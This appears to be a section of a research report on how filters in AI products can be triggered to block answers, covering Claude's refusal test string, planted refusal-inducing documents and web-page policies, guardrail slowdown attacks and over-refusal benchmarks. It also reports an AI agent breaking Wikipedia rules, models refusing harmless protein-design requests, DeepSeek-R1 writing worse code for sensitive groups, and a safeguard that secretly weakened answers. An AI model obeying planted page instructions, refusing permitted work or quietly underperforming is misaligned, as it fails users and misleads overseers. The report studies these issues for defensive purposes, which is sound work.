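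Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) says the string didn't work. That is true of the second attempt but probably not of the first. An editor who searched the public records of the agent's code found that its operator had changed the code between the two. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post by clawtom on the agent's blog, describes the agent's breakdown during the first attempt in detail. An AI agent's account of its own breakdown calls for some caution, especially since the operator told 404 Media that they might have suggested writing about the episode, but the account matches the code changes.

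According to the post, every scheduled run that fetched the talk page stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which made it look as if the agent had done something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from the agent's task list did not help, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. The operator then added code to replace the string before Claude could read it, and cleared the saved context.

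The same trick has less benign uses. Frichette points out that if a company used Claude to check customers' accounts for rule-breaking, a customer could have planted the string to escape the check. Malware authors also reportedly plant text meant to make AI tools refuse to analyze a file.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI repaired the filters

According to Frichette, the string no longer worked by May 2026. It had also disappeared from a later version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, and the current page, *Handle streaming refusals*, offers no replacement. The current page tells developers which category of policy a refusal falls under, advises them to retry refused requests on a fallback model, and still tells them to reset the conversation. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that monitors only for errors will miss it. That may be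 part of the reason the Wikipedia agent's failure was so hard to find.

| | ChatGPT's blocked names | Claude's test string |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed name in its usual spelling | A published string, anywhere in the text Claude read |
| Filter action | Delete the answer, show an error and end the chat | Stop the answer, and refuse again until the history is cleared |
| Beneficiary | OpenAI, and perhaps people tired of false stories about themselves | Developers running tests, then site owners and Wikipedia editors |
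| Victim | Users, people on the list and anyone who shares their name | Users whose chats took in the string, and operators of agents |
| Repair | OpenAI removed one name within days; at least one other stayed for months | Anthropic disabled the string by May 2026 |

People will often set off a name filter by accident because names are part of ordinary writing. The test string caused hardly any accidents of that kind because it was too long to type by chance. But it was public, had no legitimate use outside testing, and worked when it appeared in text written by strangers, so it was a much better tool for stopping Claude on purpose.

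The fixes also had different drawbacks. OpenAI could unblock the name David Mayer without changing the rest of the list, but whatever legal or privacy concern put each remaining name there still applies. Anthropic could disable its string without letting any harmful material through, but doing so would remove a convenient test. It might have kept the test by accepting the string only from developers and ignoring it in web pages, which would have required the software to separate trusted from untrusted text.

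### The site owner's choice and the user's loss

Site owners have good reasons to keep AI systems from reading their sites, and no obligation to write for them. Owners pay for the site and may get nothing back when a chatbot summarises it, and some also get spam.

Anthropic's official guidance, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, says site owners can block the company's bots, protect pages with a password, ask for a page's removal, or add a "noindex" tag, which asks search companies to leave the page out of their results. A password also keeps out human readers, and a noindex tag can make a page harder to find in an ordinary search. Blocking the bots affects only Anthropic, but the site owner has to trust the company to respect the request. The string appealed to people partly because it didn't require that trust.

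It also put most of the cost on the wrong person. A user who asks Claude about a blocked page should lose that page and nothing else. With the string, the user could lose the rest of the conversation, and the notice on the screen blamed safety filters without mentioning the website. Some users must have wondered what they had said wrong. For a casual question, starting a new chat is a small price. It is a larger one after an afternoon's work, or for a business whose software keeps replaying the same history. (Laboratory tests have since shown that web pages can induce refusals without any official string, so the problem did not end with Anthropic's repair.)

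The harm Aphyr's use of the string caused to users who never chose the block seems too large for what a site owner gained, particularly with no evidence that the string reduced spam. Using it would have been easy to defend if the refusal had applied only to the page and the notice had named the site.

The Wikipedia editors had a stronger case because they were trying to stop an agent that was breaking the site's rules. But talk pages are public, so anyone else who asked Claude to read the page could also have lost their conversation. The editors also had a narrower tool. After the string failed the second time, they removed the account's right to edit its own talk page, which cut the agent off from Wikipedia without affecting anyone else.

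## Measurements of deployed systems from outside

The bloggers and Wikipedia editors who used Claude's test string could see that it worked, but they didn't count how often. Outside researchers can measure how often an AI Overview appears in Google's results, without access to Google's systems, by running thousands of searches and saving the results pages. Three studies of this kind provide some evidence about what makes the summaries disappear and which part of the product removes them, although none was designed to look for accidental controls.

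### Summaries that Google wrote and then hid

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, searched Google for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care on 8 and 9 April 2025. They took the questions from a public collection of real Bing searches, reworded some of them, and ran every search from a New York address without logging in. Google displayed an AI Overview for 1,272 of the questions, or 84%.

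The researchers also examined the code of each page. For 157 of the 236 questions that seemed not to get a summary (about two-thirds), Google had included one in the code, but the browser did not display it. Users would have seen either nothing in its place or a notice that an AI Overview was not available.

The hidden summaries were much worse than the visible ones. Annotators rated 16% of hidden summaries as having low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of visible ones. When the page also had a featured snippet, 31% of hidden summaries agreed with it, compared with 67% of visible ones. The hidden text often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

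These findings point to a layer that acts after generation:

1. Google sent the text of the summary to the browser, so a model had already written it.
2. A filter that stops the model from starting would have left no text to find.
3. A random display fault, or an experiment that withholds summaries from a random share of users, would hide good and bad summaries alike. Google mostly displayed the good ones.

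This shows when the filter took effect, but not whether it checked the question or the summary. Google might check the question while the model is writing, then hide the finished summary if the check comes back positive. A question about abortion could trigger such a check and also tend to get a poor summary, even if the summary's quality played no part in the decision. Asking the same question many times would help separate the two explanations. If the summary is visible on some runs and hidden on others, and the hidden versions are consistently worse, the filter is probably checking the summary. Hu and colleagues took a single snapshot, so their data can't settle this. It is also unclear whether the layer is a safety filter, since an irrelevant answer about baby food is a problem of quality rather than safety.

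The study is even weaker evidence about swearing. The Bing collection leaves out offensive and pornographic searches, so the sample probably contained no swear words. Some pages with a hidden summary also kept their featured snippet, but the snippet disappeared along with the summary the one time SlashGear tested this with a swear word. Anyone could add a swear word to a search and look for a hidden summary in the page code. Finding one would show that Google wrote the summary and then hid it. If there were none, Google could still have written a summary, rejected it and deleted it before sending the page.

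Milder wording changes also had some effect. The researchers wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of some yes-or-no questions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Summaries appeared for 76% of the positive versions and 87% of the negative ones, a difference too small to let users reliably turn summaries off by rewording a question.

### Why few political searches get a summary

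In a much broader study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries across 19 topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using a fresh browser profile each time. Only 13.7% of the queries produced a summary, compared with 84% for the baby-care questions. The rate was lower mainly because most trending queries aren't questions.

| Type of search | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
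|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Not questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Two words | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Six or more words | 3,608 | 58.1% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
| Climate | 1,735 | 7.4% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 3.5% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the low rate of summaries for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion, in line with Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. They may be right, but the rates for other categories make this weak evidence. Climate, a category full of weather forecasts, has almost the same rate as politics, and beauty has a lower one. Health is at least as sensitive as politics, yet health searches get summaries nearly twice as often as the average search.

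The form of the searches could explain most of the gap. Many trending political searches may be just a politician's name, and two-word searches rarely get a summary on any topic. At the study's overall rates, a set of searches split evenly between two-word and three-word phrases, with no questions among them, would get summaries about 8% of the time, close to the 7.5% for politics. The study doesn't break down the politics rate by form of search, so it doesn't show whether a political question gets a summary less often than a similar question about football.

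Breaking news is another possible explanation. Google says it tries to keep summaries off rapidly evolving topics, and political searches usually trend because something has just happened. A rule about breaking news would lower the rate of summaries on these searches even if it didn't specifically cover politics.

Journalists have also compared searches that differ only in the person named. In October 2025, The Independent asked Google whether Donald Trump was in cognitive decline and got a notice that no AI Overview was available. The same question about Joe Biden produced a summary, according to Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*. Query length and form can't explain the difference. But Trump was the sitting president and so much more likely to be in the news, and this was a single pair of searches. The Verge had earlier got the notice for a question about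 Trump and dementia, but it no longer appeared when The Independent tried the same search. Google replied that its systems automatically determine where an AI response is useful, and that the result is "not always 100 percent consistent".

*Google appears to be throttling AI searches* (Kennedy, 2025) quotes The Verge's suggestions that Google may have worried about getting a sensitive subject wrong or about how the president would react. Either motive could produce the same search results pages, so more searches wouldn't distinguish between them.

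In Xu's data, however, whether Google showed a summary for a given query was fairly stable. The researchers compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on different days. In 95.9% of pairs, a summary appeared both times or neither time, compared with about 76% expected if summaries appeared at random at the overall rate. A person who finds a phrasing that brings up no summary can therefore probably rely on it for a while. The wording of the summaries was much less stable, and was identical in only 0.06% of the pairs in which both searches produced one.

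### A label that keeps posts out of the summaries

Google's policies allow Reddit's adult communities to appear in ordinary search results but bar AI Overviews from citing them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) used this rule as a natural experiment, with adult communities as the control group. When AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, only general communities could gain readers from the summaries. The researchers tracked comments in 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After the expansion, daily comments in general communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult ones.

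Comments in the average general community rose 8.7%, from 105.4 to 114.5 a day, while those in the average adult community fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The relative figure of 12.0% combines the rise with the fall, so more than a quarter of it comes from a decline in communities that the summaries never cited. This method is reasonable if general communities would otherwise have declined by the same amount, but nobody can observe whether they would have.

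The result is sensitive to that assumption. In the researchers' test, it stops being statistically significant if the two groups drifted apart after the expansion, for unrelated reasons, by more than 30% of the largest such drift before it. The effect was also no longer detectable by November 2025, after Google launched AI Mode worldwide. The 12.0% figure is best treated as a rough estimate for one period.

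The evidence that Google enforced the exclusion is more direct. On 2 April 2026, the researchers typed the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts into Google by hand, because Google may treat automated searches differently. An AI Overview appeared for 285 of the 500 titles from general communities and 190 of the 500 from adult communities. None of those 190 overviews cited an adult community, so the true citation rate is probably below 2%.

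So an adult community's title often didn't stop a summary from appearing. The exclusion seems to apply to the pages that the model can use as sources, which is a different place from the layer that hides finished summaries. (Many adult communities mostly share pictures, so their posts may also give a summary little to cite.)

Either a community's moderators or Reddit's own classification system can label a post as adult. The study counted a community as adult if more than half its posts in December 2023 had that label. The label, which describes content to readers, lined up exactly with whether Google's AI would use a community's posts. Moderators who wanted to stay in ordinary search results but out of AI summaries could try marking harmless posts as adult. Websites had a reason to want a similar option, because the controls available to them in early 2026 also affected their ordinary results.

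This would give moderators an accidental control that is easy to operate. It would have side effects, because Reddit leaves adult communities out of the default feed for logged-out visitors. If the 12.0% estimate is roughly right, a community might also have lost some comments.

Zhang and colleagues report no community that used the label for this purpose, and it isn't known whether any has. Their study would probably have missed it, because they fixed each community's status in December 2023 and ignored later changes. It's also uncertain whether using the label this way would work. The communities they checked in April 2026 were large, well-established adult ones, so Google may have recognised explicit material in the posts without relying on the label. A paired test with harmless posts, some labelled as adult and some not, would show whether the label alone has an effect.

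### Election questions that stop a chatbot

Audits of chatbots have found filters that respond to topics, not only to listed words. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while ChatGPT answered most. Microsoft's Copilot fell in between, and its page code suggested that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer in May 2024.

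The researchers tested Copilot with 100 prompts in ten languages, running each prompt twice. Copilot blocked 93% of English prompts about the European election but only 23% of Greek ones. For the US election, it blocked 96% of prompts in English and 20% in German. Mentioning an election was therefore a nearly reliable way to stop Copilot from answering in English, but not in German.

A smaller test changed only certain keywords, such as which election the prompt named. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of prompts with US keywords and 72% of those with European ones. In the larger test, though, the overall difference across 20 matched pairs of prompts was two percentage points. The effect of a keyword seems to depend a lot on the sentence around it, so results from a few paired tests can easily be misleading.

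Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European prompts by hand in four languages. Copilot's blocking rate had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Microsoft had apparently changed the filter, and the researchers found out by chance. A user who had learned to stop Copilot by mentioning an election would now fail more than two-thirds of the time.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict how voters viewed Kamala Harris in the 2024 US election, but did not refuse for Trump. An accident of training seems at least as likely an explanation as the deliberate guardrails the study conjectures, since a deliberate rule would presumably have covered both candidates. Haiku also gave one particular refusal often. A repeated message may suggest a separate filter to auditors, but a model can also repeat itself.

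### Working out where a filter sits

The best way to separate a model from the filters around it is to run the model alone. Outsiders can do this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. If the app blocks a question that the model answers when run alone, the block probably comes from the app. If the model also refuses when run alone, its training is enough to explain the refusal.

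Training does explain some of it. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship within R1 itself and collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. It also tested them on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave a stock answer favourable to China 12.9% of the time and refused 0.5% of the time. Selecting prompts that R1 censored exaggerates how much more it censors in general, but the comparison still shows that two models from one company can react very differently to the same topic.

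*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. Sensitive terms from the prompt nearly always appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answer. The study suggests that either a filter or the model's training could be responsible. Reasoning tends to be longer than the answer, so some of this difference would probably appear on harmless topics too.

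*Six misconceptions* is a little too pessimistic in calling the boundary between model and filter "empirically opaque" for models whose weights are secret. Hidden text in a results page shows that the product acted after the model wrote something, and ChatGPT's blocked names caused errors in the app but not in the API. However, this evidence is available only by luck, and a company can remove it with a small change to its software.

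Outsiders can use a paired test with enough repetitions to find out whether people can use a filter as a control, even without knowing where the filter sits. If a trigger works 60 times out of 60, it probably fails less than 5% of the time, at least for similar requests made in the same week. Nobody seems to have published such a test for swearing in Google searches.

Outside tests can't reveal a filter's threshold directly, or whether its builders meant it to protect users, improve quality or avoid a political row. Those questions need evidence from the company. Outside tests work best when the filter's effect is easy to see, such as a missing summary or a blocked answer. If a filter makes an answer slightly worse with no visible sign, an outsider may not know there is anything to measure.

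## Controlled experiments on filters that misfire

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the trigger and count how often it sets off the filter, whereas an outsider who sees a blocked answer in a finished product has to guess the cause. These experiments show that harmless text can set off some filters nearly every time, but many of the experiments tested a filter by itself and not inside a product.

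### A short string that blocked almost every request

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025, first released in 2024) examined how an attacker could use false positives to lock someone else out of a chatbot, which is a denial-of-service attack. Chat programs often wrap each message in a template stored in a configuration file on the user's computer. In the main scenario, the attacker uses a software flaw or a phishing message to insert a short string into that template. The program then adds the string to every request, and the filter on the server rejects them all.

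The researchers began with an openly harmful request to find a suitable string. An automated search then shortened and scrambled the request, keeping only versions that still set off the filter. The resulting strings looked like a few words of nonsense. The researchers tested them on harmless general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises.

Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a guard model with public weights, block more than 97% of these requests. Banning toxic words from the strings made them longer but hardly less effective. The strings worked best at the end of a request and when the request was short. Llama Guard 3 was also easier to trigger than the original Llama Guard, with strings in random positions setting it off 83.5% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the original.

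That search relied on access to the filter's weights. Without that access, the researchers still got Llama Guard 3 to block about 85% of requests when they put the string at the end, but the rate was only 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Strings tuned on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

Another version of the attack corrupted the model's training. After fine-tuning on 20 planted examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

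Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences, one that randomly alters the text before it reaches the filter and one that adds protective wording. Both made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. An operator would probably do better to check the template for text that nobody remembers writing.

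Finding one of these strings takes skill, but using it doesn't. Anyone could copy a published one.

### Newer models and more plausible triggers

Attacks that plant strings of nonsense in documents to block a model's answers work less well on newer models. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in retrieval systems, where a model answers from documents that a search step fetches. An older attack that plants an optimised string in one document stopped 64% of answers from Llama-3-8B but 22% from GPT-5.2. Another, which plants a crude harmful instruction, fell from 75% to 6%.

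Their own method gives the model a reason to refuse. For each question, another model writes a document that contains no instructions but makes answering look risky, for example by inventing a court order against disclosing the information. With one such document in the collection, GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76%, 69% and 95% of questions from three standard sets. A filter that screened new documents for planted instructions lowered these figures to 73%, 68% and 76%.

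The documents also worked on models they weren't written for. Those tuned on Llama-3-8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of the questions in one set. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse over much the same risks, which seems plausible. If so, switching to another company's model is a weak defence. The other defences they tried had mixed results. Rewording the question cut the documents' success rate from 69% to 44% on one set but slightly raised it on another.

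Two details make the attack less alarming. The researchers counted any failure to answer as a success, including a model saying it was unable to answer, so some successes may reflect confusion about the sources rather than a safety judgement. Each document also targets a single question, which could suit someone who wants a chatbot to stay silent about one subject but wouldn't stop it from answering other questions.

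A filter can also disrupt a product without reaching a decision. Some agents now use a second language model as a guardrail, which reasons about each proposed action before allowing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, wrote text that made such guardrails reason for far longer than necessary. Across eight models, the guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. In four complete agent systems, the worst delays were 18 to 148 times normal. Where several agents shared a guardrail, one planted document could delay all of them.

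A time limit on the filter doesn't solve this, because the developer still has to decide what happens when time runs out. If the product lets the action go ahead, the attacker has bypassed the filter. Blocking the action is safer for an agent that can spend money or delete files, but it gives the attacker an accidental control, because text that slows the filter can then stop the agent.

### Web pages written to be refused

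Site owners had improvised with Claude's test string to keep the model away. Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed a deliberate version of this tactic for several chatbots in *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, a study presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP. They hid a policy in a page's code, where human visitors wouldn't see it, and tried to make the chatbots refuse to discuss the page, leave out certain details, or link to the original source.

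The researchers built 15 websites with invented content, mostly homepages of people who don't exist, and added two real homepages with the owners' consent. One AI model wrote the hidden policy and revised it after seeing how a web-connected chatbot responded. An ordinary privacy notice had success rates between 0% and 10%. A policy with explicit instructions and an example reply succeeded much more often.

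| Model | Refused to discuss the page | Left out the chosen details | Pointed to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 81% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen 3 | 98% | 85% | 95% |

These figures are for pages hosted on GitHub. Users could often get around the policy by telling the chatbot to ignore it. When they did, GPT-4o still refused only 35% of the time. A stricter policy, with repeated rules and no exceptions, raised that to 90%.

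Whether a policy worked depended heavily on its placement. On GPT-4o, a policy worked every time at the top of the page's code, 15% of the time in the middle and 5% at the bottom. On Gemini, a policy had no effect in the page's metadata but worked 87% of the time as transparent text in the body. Aphyr also had trouble finding a position where the test string worked.

The invented pages made the task easier in one respect, because a chatbot had nowhere else to learn about a person who doesn't exist, whereas it could refuse to use a newspaper's page and still find the same news elsewhere. The results for reasoning models were also inconsistent. In a comparison that pooled o3 and o4-mini, the success rate on invented sites was 62%, below o4-mini's 94% or more in the main test.

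This method is fairer to users than the test string. In the researchers' example, the chatbot explains that the website's policy limits what it can say and gives a link, so the user knows the website is responsible. *Confundo* (2026) offers altered page code that stops unauthorised retrieval systems from answering correctly while the page looks unchanged to visitors. That approach is much less fair to users, who can work around a refusal but may believe a wrong answer.

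However, the hidden policy works mainly because the chatbot follows instructions from a web page, not because a safety filter fires. Developers have good reason to stop this, since a page that can make a chatbot refuse can probably make it do something worse. Li and colleagues found that the crude instruction in their tests had nearly stopped working on GPT-5.2, but a refusal instruction inside a safety warning about the question still stopped 88% of answers on one set. The success rates from 2025 may therefore have fallen, though probably not to zero.

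### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Researchers call a model's refusal of a harmless request over-refusal. The first benchmark devoted to it, XSTest, has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Recent guard models do well on it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%, or 12 of the 250 questions, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0%, or 10 questions.

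A good score on XSTest may no longer mean much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated new borderline questions and found that models' scores on them had little relation to their XSTest scores. This may be partly because developers have been able to train on XSTest's public questions since 2023. On the new questions, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. Models refused 16% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3% of those about illegal activities.

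The most informative experiments keep the task the same and change only the sensitive part. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applied the same task to three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026.

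| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or tightly controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The table gives the share of requests each model refused. Grok's results show that a model can refuse most of the riskiest requests without refusing many harmless ones, so the correlation in *SSP-Bench* is a tendency and not a law. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, while refusals in the riskiest group were already at 100%. On this test, then, users lost a lot and safety gained almost nothing. (The benchmark can't show whether the newer version was harder to jailbreak.)

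Averages also hid some reliable triggers. The four Claude models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of those to design an enzyme and all 60 of those to make a protein more stable. The last figure comes from only three different requests, so it is weak evidence about the topic in general. But three requests that always trigger a refusal would be enough for someone who wanted to stop those models.

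Changing the instructions given to the model before the request moved Claude's refusal rates by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other three models in that test. Nearly all of Claude's refusals gave the same kind of reason, which suggests to Weidener and colleagues a policy filter with a few standard replies. They sensibly treat the results as measurements of the whole service, not of the model alone.

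### Single words out of context

Many products now include a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in text for the model to obey. These attacks often contain words like "ignore" and "override", and a detector can learn to react to the words themselves.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts that contain one, two or three trigger words. IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none, so models can avoid over-reacting to single words, at least on this test.

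Defences built into the model can be far worse. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two methods of training models to resist injection, using 61 harmless samples. Models trained with one method, StruQ, refused about 70% of the samples, including documentation on how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a file. Models trained with the other, SecAlign, refused 3–7% of ordinary samples but 45–65% of those that also mentioned security. They had apparently learned to react to a combination of words rather than to their meaning.

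*PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined which words counted most towards a simple detector classifying a prompt as an injection. Words about overriding instructions were prominent, but they also appeared in 23% of 872 difficult but harmless prompts from outside sources. The two more complex detectors in the study made similar mistakes, but their decisions could not be inspected in the same way. Trained defences can also learn shortcuts based on position. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defended models increasingly suppressed the later parts of a prompt, even when all of it was harmless.

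Zhong and colleagues found a single-word trigger by chance. Before they had protected any pages, Gemini reliably refused requests to "retrieve" information from a site but often answered requests to "tell me about" the same subject. A user who knew this could change the verb to control whether Gemini answered.

### When a sensitive word spoils unrelated work

A trigger can change what a user gets without causing a refusal. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether politically sensitive words affected the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. It ran each combination five times.

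Without any added details in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. With so many versions of the prompt and only 250 answers for each, one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The overall evidence is stronger, because CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for several sensitive terms, including references to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

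In a follow-up, R1 repeatedly built a web app for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. Comparable websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole solution in its visible reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the public weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so these refusals must come from the model's training. The cause of the weaker code is less certain. CrowdStrike suggests that training on political loyalty gave these terms negative associations, which then spread to unrelated work, a reasonable guess that the experiment doesn't test.

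A refusal that happens 45% of the time is an unreliable off switch. The drop in code quality is even less useful as a control, except perhaps for sabotage, but it could do more harm because the customer gets code that looks finished. A developer who only counts refusals would miss this drop.

### What carries over to real products

Laboratory attackers usually know which filter they face. The difference between 97% on Llama Guard 3 and 0.7% on GPT-4o shows how much that can matter, so a particular string is unlikely to work on a product whose filter is secret. Triggers that rely on meaning transfer better because many models refuse requests over the same broad risks.

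Researchers also tend to run a filter alone and treat every flag as a block. A product might only log the flag, or pass the request to a more careful second check, as Anthropic's cascade does. Users would then notice false positives less often than the laboratory rate. But in a product with several filters, any one of them might flag a harmless request, and chat software that resends the whole conversation with each new message can turn one false positive into a long series. Most of these experiments tested single requests and would have missed these repeated false positives.

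The results from Zhong and colleagues and Weidener and colleagues apply most directly to deployed products, because both teams tested services as companies delivered them. However, Weidener and colleagues used APIs, and ChatGPT's blocked names showed that an app can have filters that its API lacks. CrowdStrike's findings should apply to any company that runs R1 from the public weights, whatever filters it adds, though refusals from those filters might mask some of R1's own.

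Li and colleagues built their own retrieval systems, in which the planted document usually reached the model. A planted document on the open web would have to outrank every other page on the subject. A company chatbot that searches a few hundred internal documents or customer reviews is a much easier target, especially if customers can add to them.

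## What developers have disclosed about fallback models and hidden safeguards

CrowdStrike needed about 30,000 test runs to show that politically sensitive words could make DeepSeek's code worse without causing a refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a safeguard to deliberately weaken some answers from its new model, Claude Fable 5. People who seemed to be developing frontier language models (the most capable kind) would get less effective help and would not be told. A day later, after protests, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and explained why it had wanted to hide the safeguard.

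### Visible and hidden safeguards in one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted partners. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic made these classifiers over-cautious so it could launch sooner. On average, they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

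What happens when a filter triggers depends on how someone reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of safety tests and disclosures, the chat apps switch to Opus automatically and name the model that answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to an automatic fallback. The same trigger can therefore give a chat user a somewhat weaker answer and stop another company's software altogether.

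The hidden safeguard covered requests such as building the software for a model's initial training or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and ruled out a fallback to another model. Instead, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5 itself while the model worked. Anthropic could change the text the model received, add numbers to its activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or attach a small set of separately trained weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

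Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose the same risks without the same safeguards, although it was unsure how serious the danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break those terms.

### The protests and the reversal

The backlash began within hours of the release. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage".

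Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. His objection applies equally to a visible safeguard.

Ready objected mainly to the secrecy. A developer who gets bad advice from Claude can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution or a hidden policy took effect. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained a ranking model for it, using the kind of technique that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. Anthropic said its classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI development, but Ready had no way to check whether the app's code triggered them.

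Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

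Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. That doesn't match the original card, and the protests Goldman describes were about a paragraph in the card. People seem to have learned of the hidden safeguard from Anthropic's disclosure rather than by detecting it in use.

### Testing the case for secrecy

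Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, so the company could ship it quickly with very few false positives.

Visible notices do make safeguards easier to probe. Someone who sees a notice after every flagged request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. Without a notice, they have to judge from the quality of the answers. Suppose a hidden safeguard cuts the model's success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%. A tester would need about 80 runs with the suspect wording and 80 with a harmless one to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. With a visible notice, one run of each might be enough.

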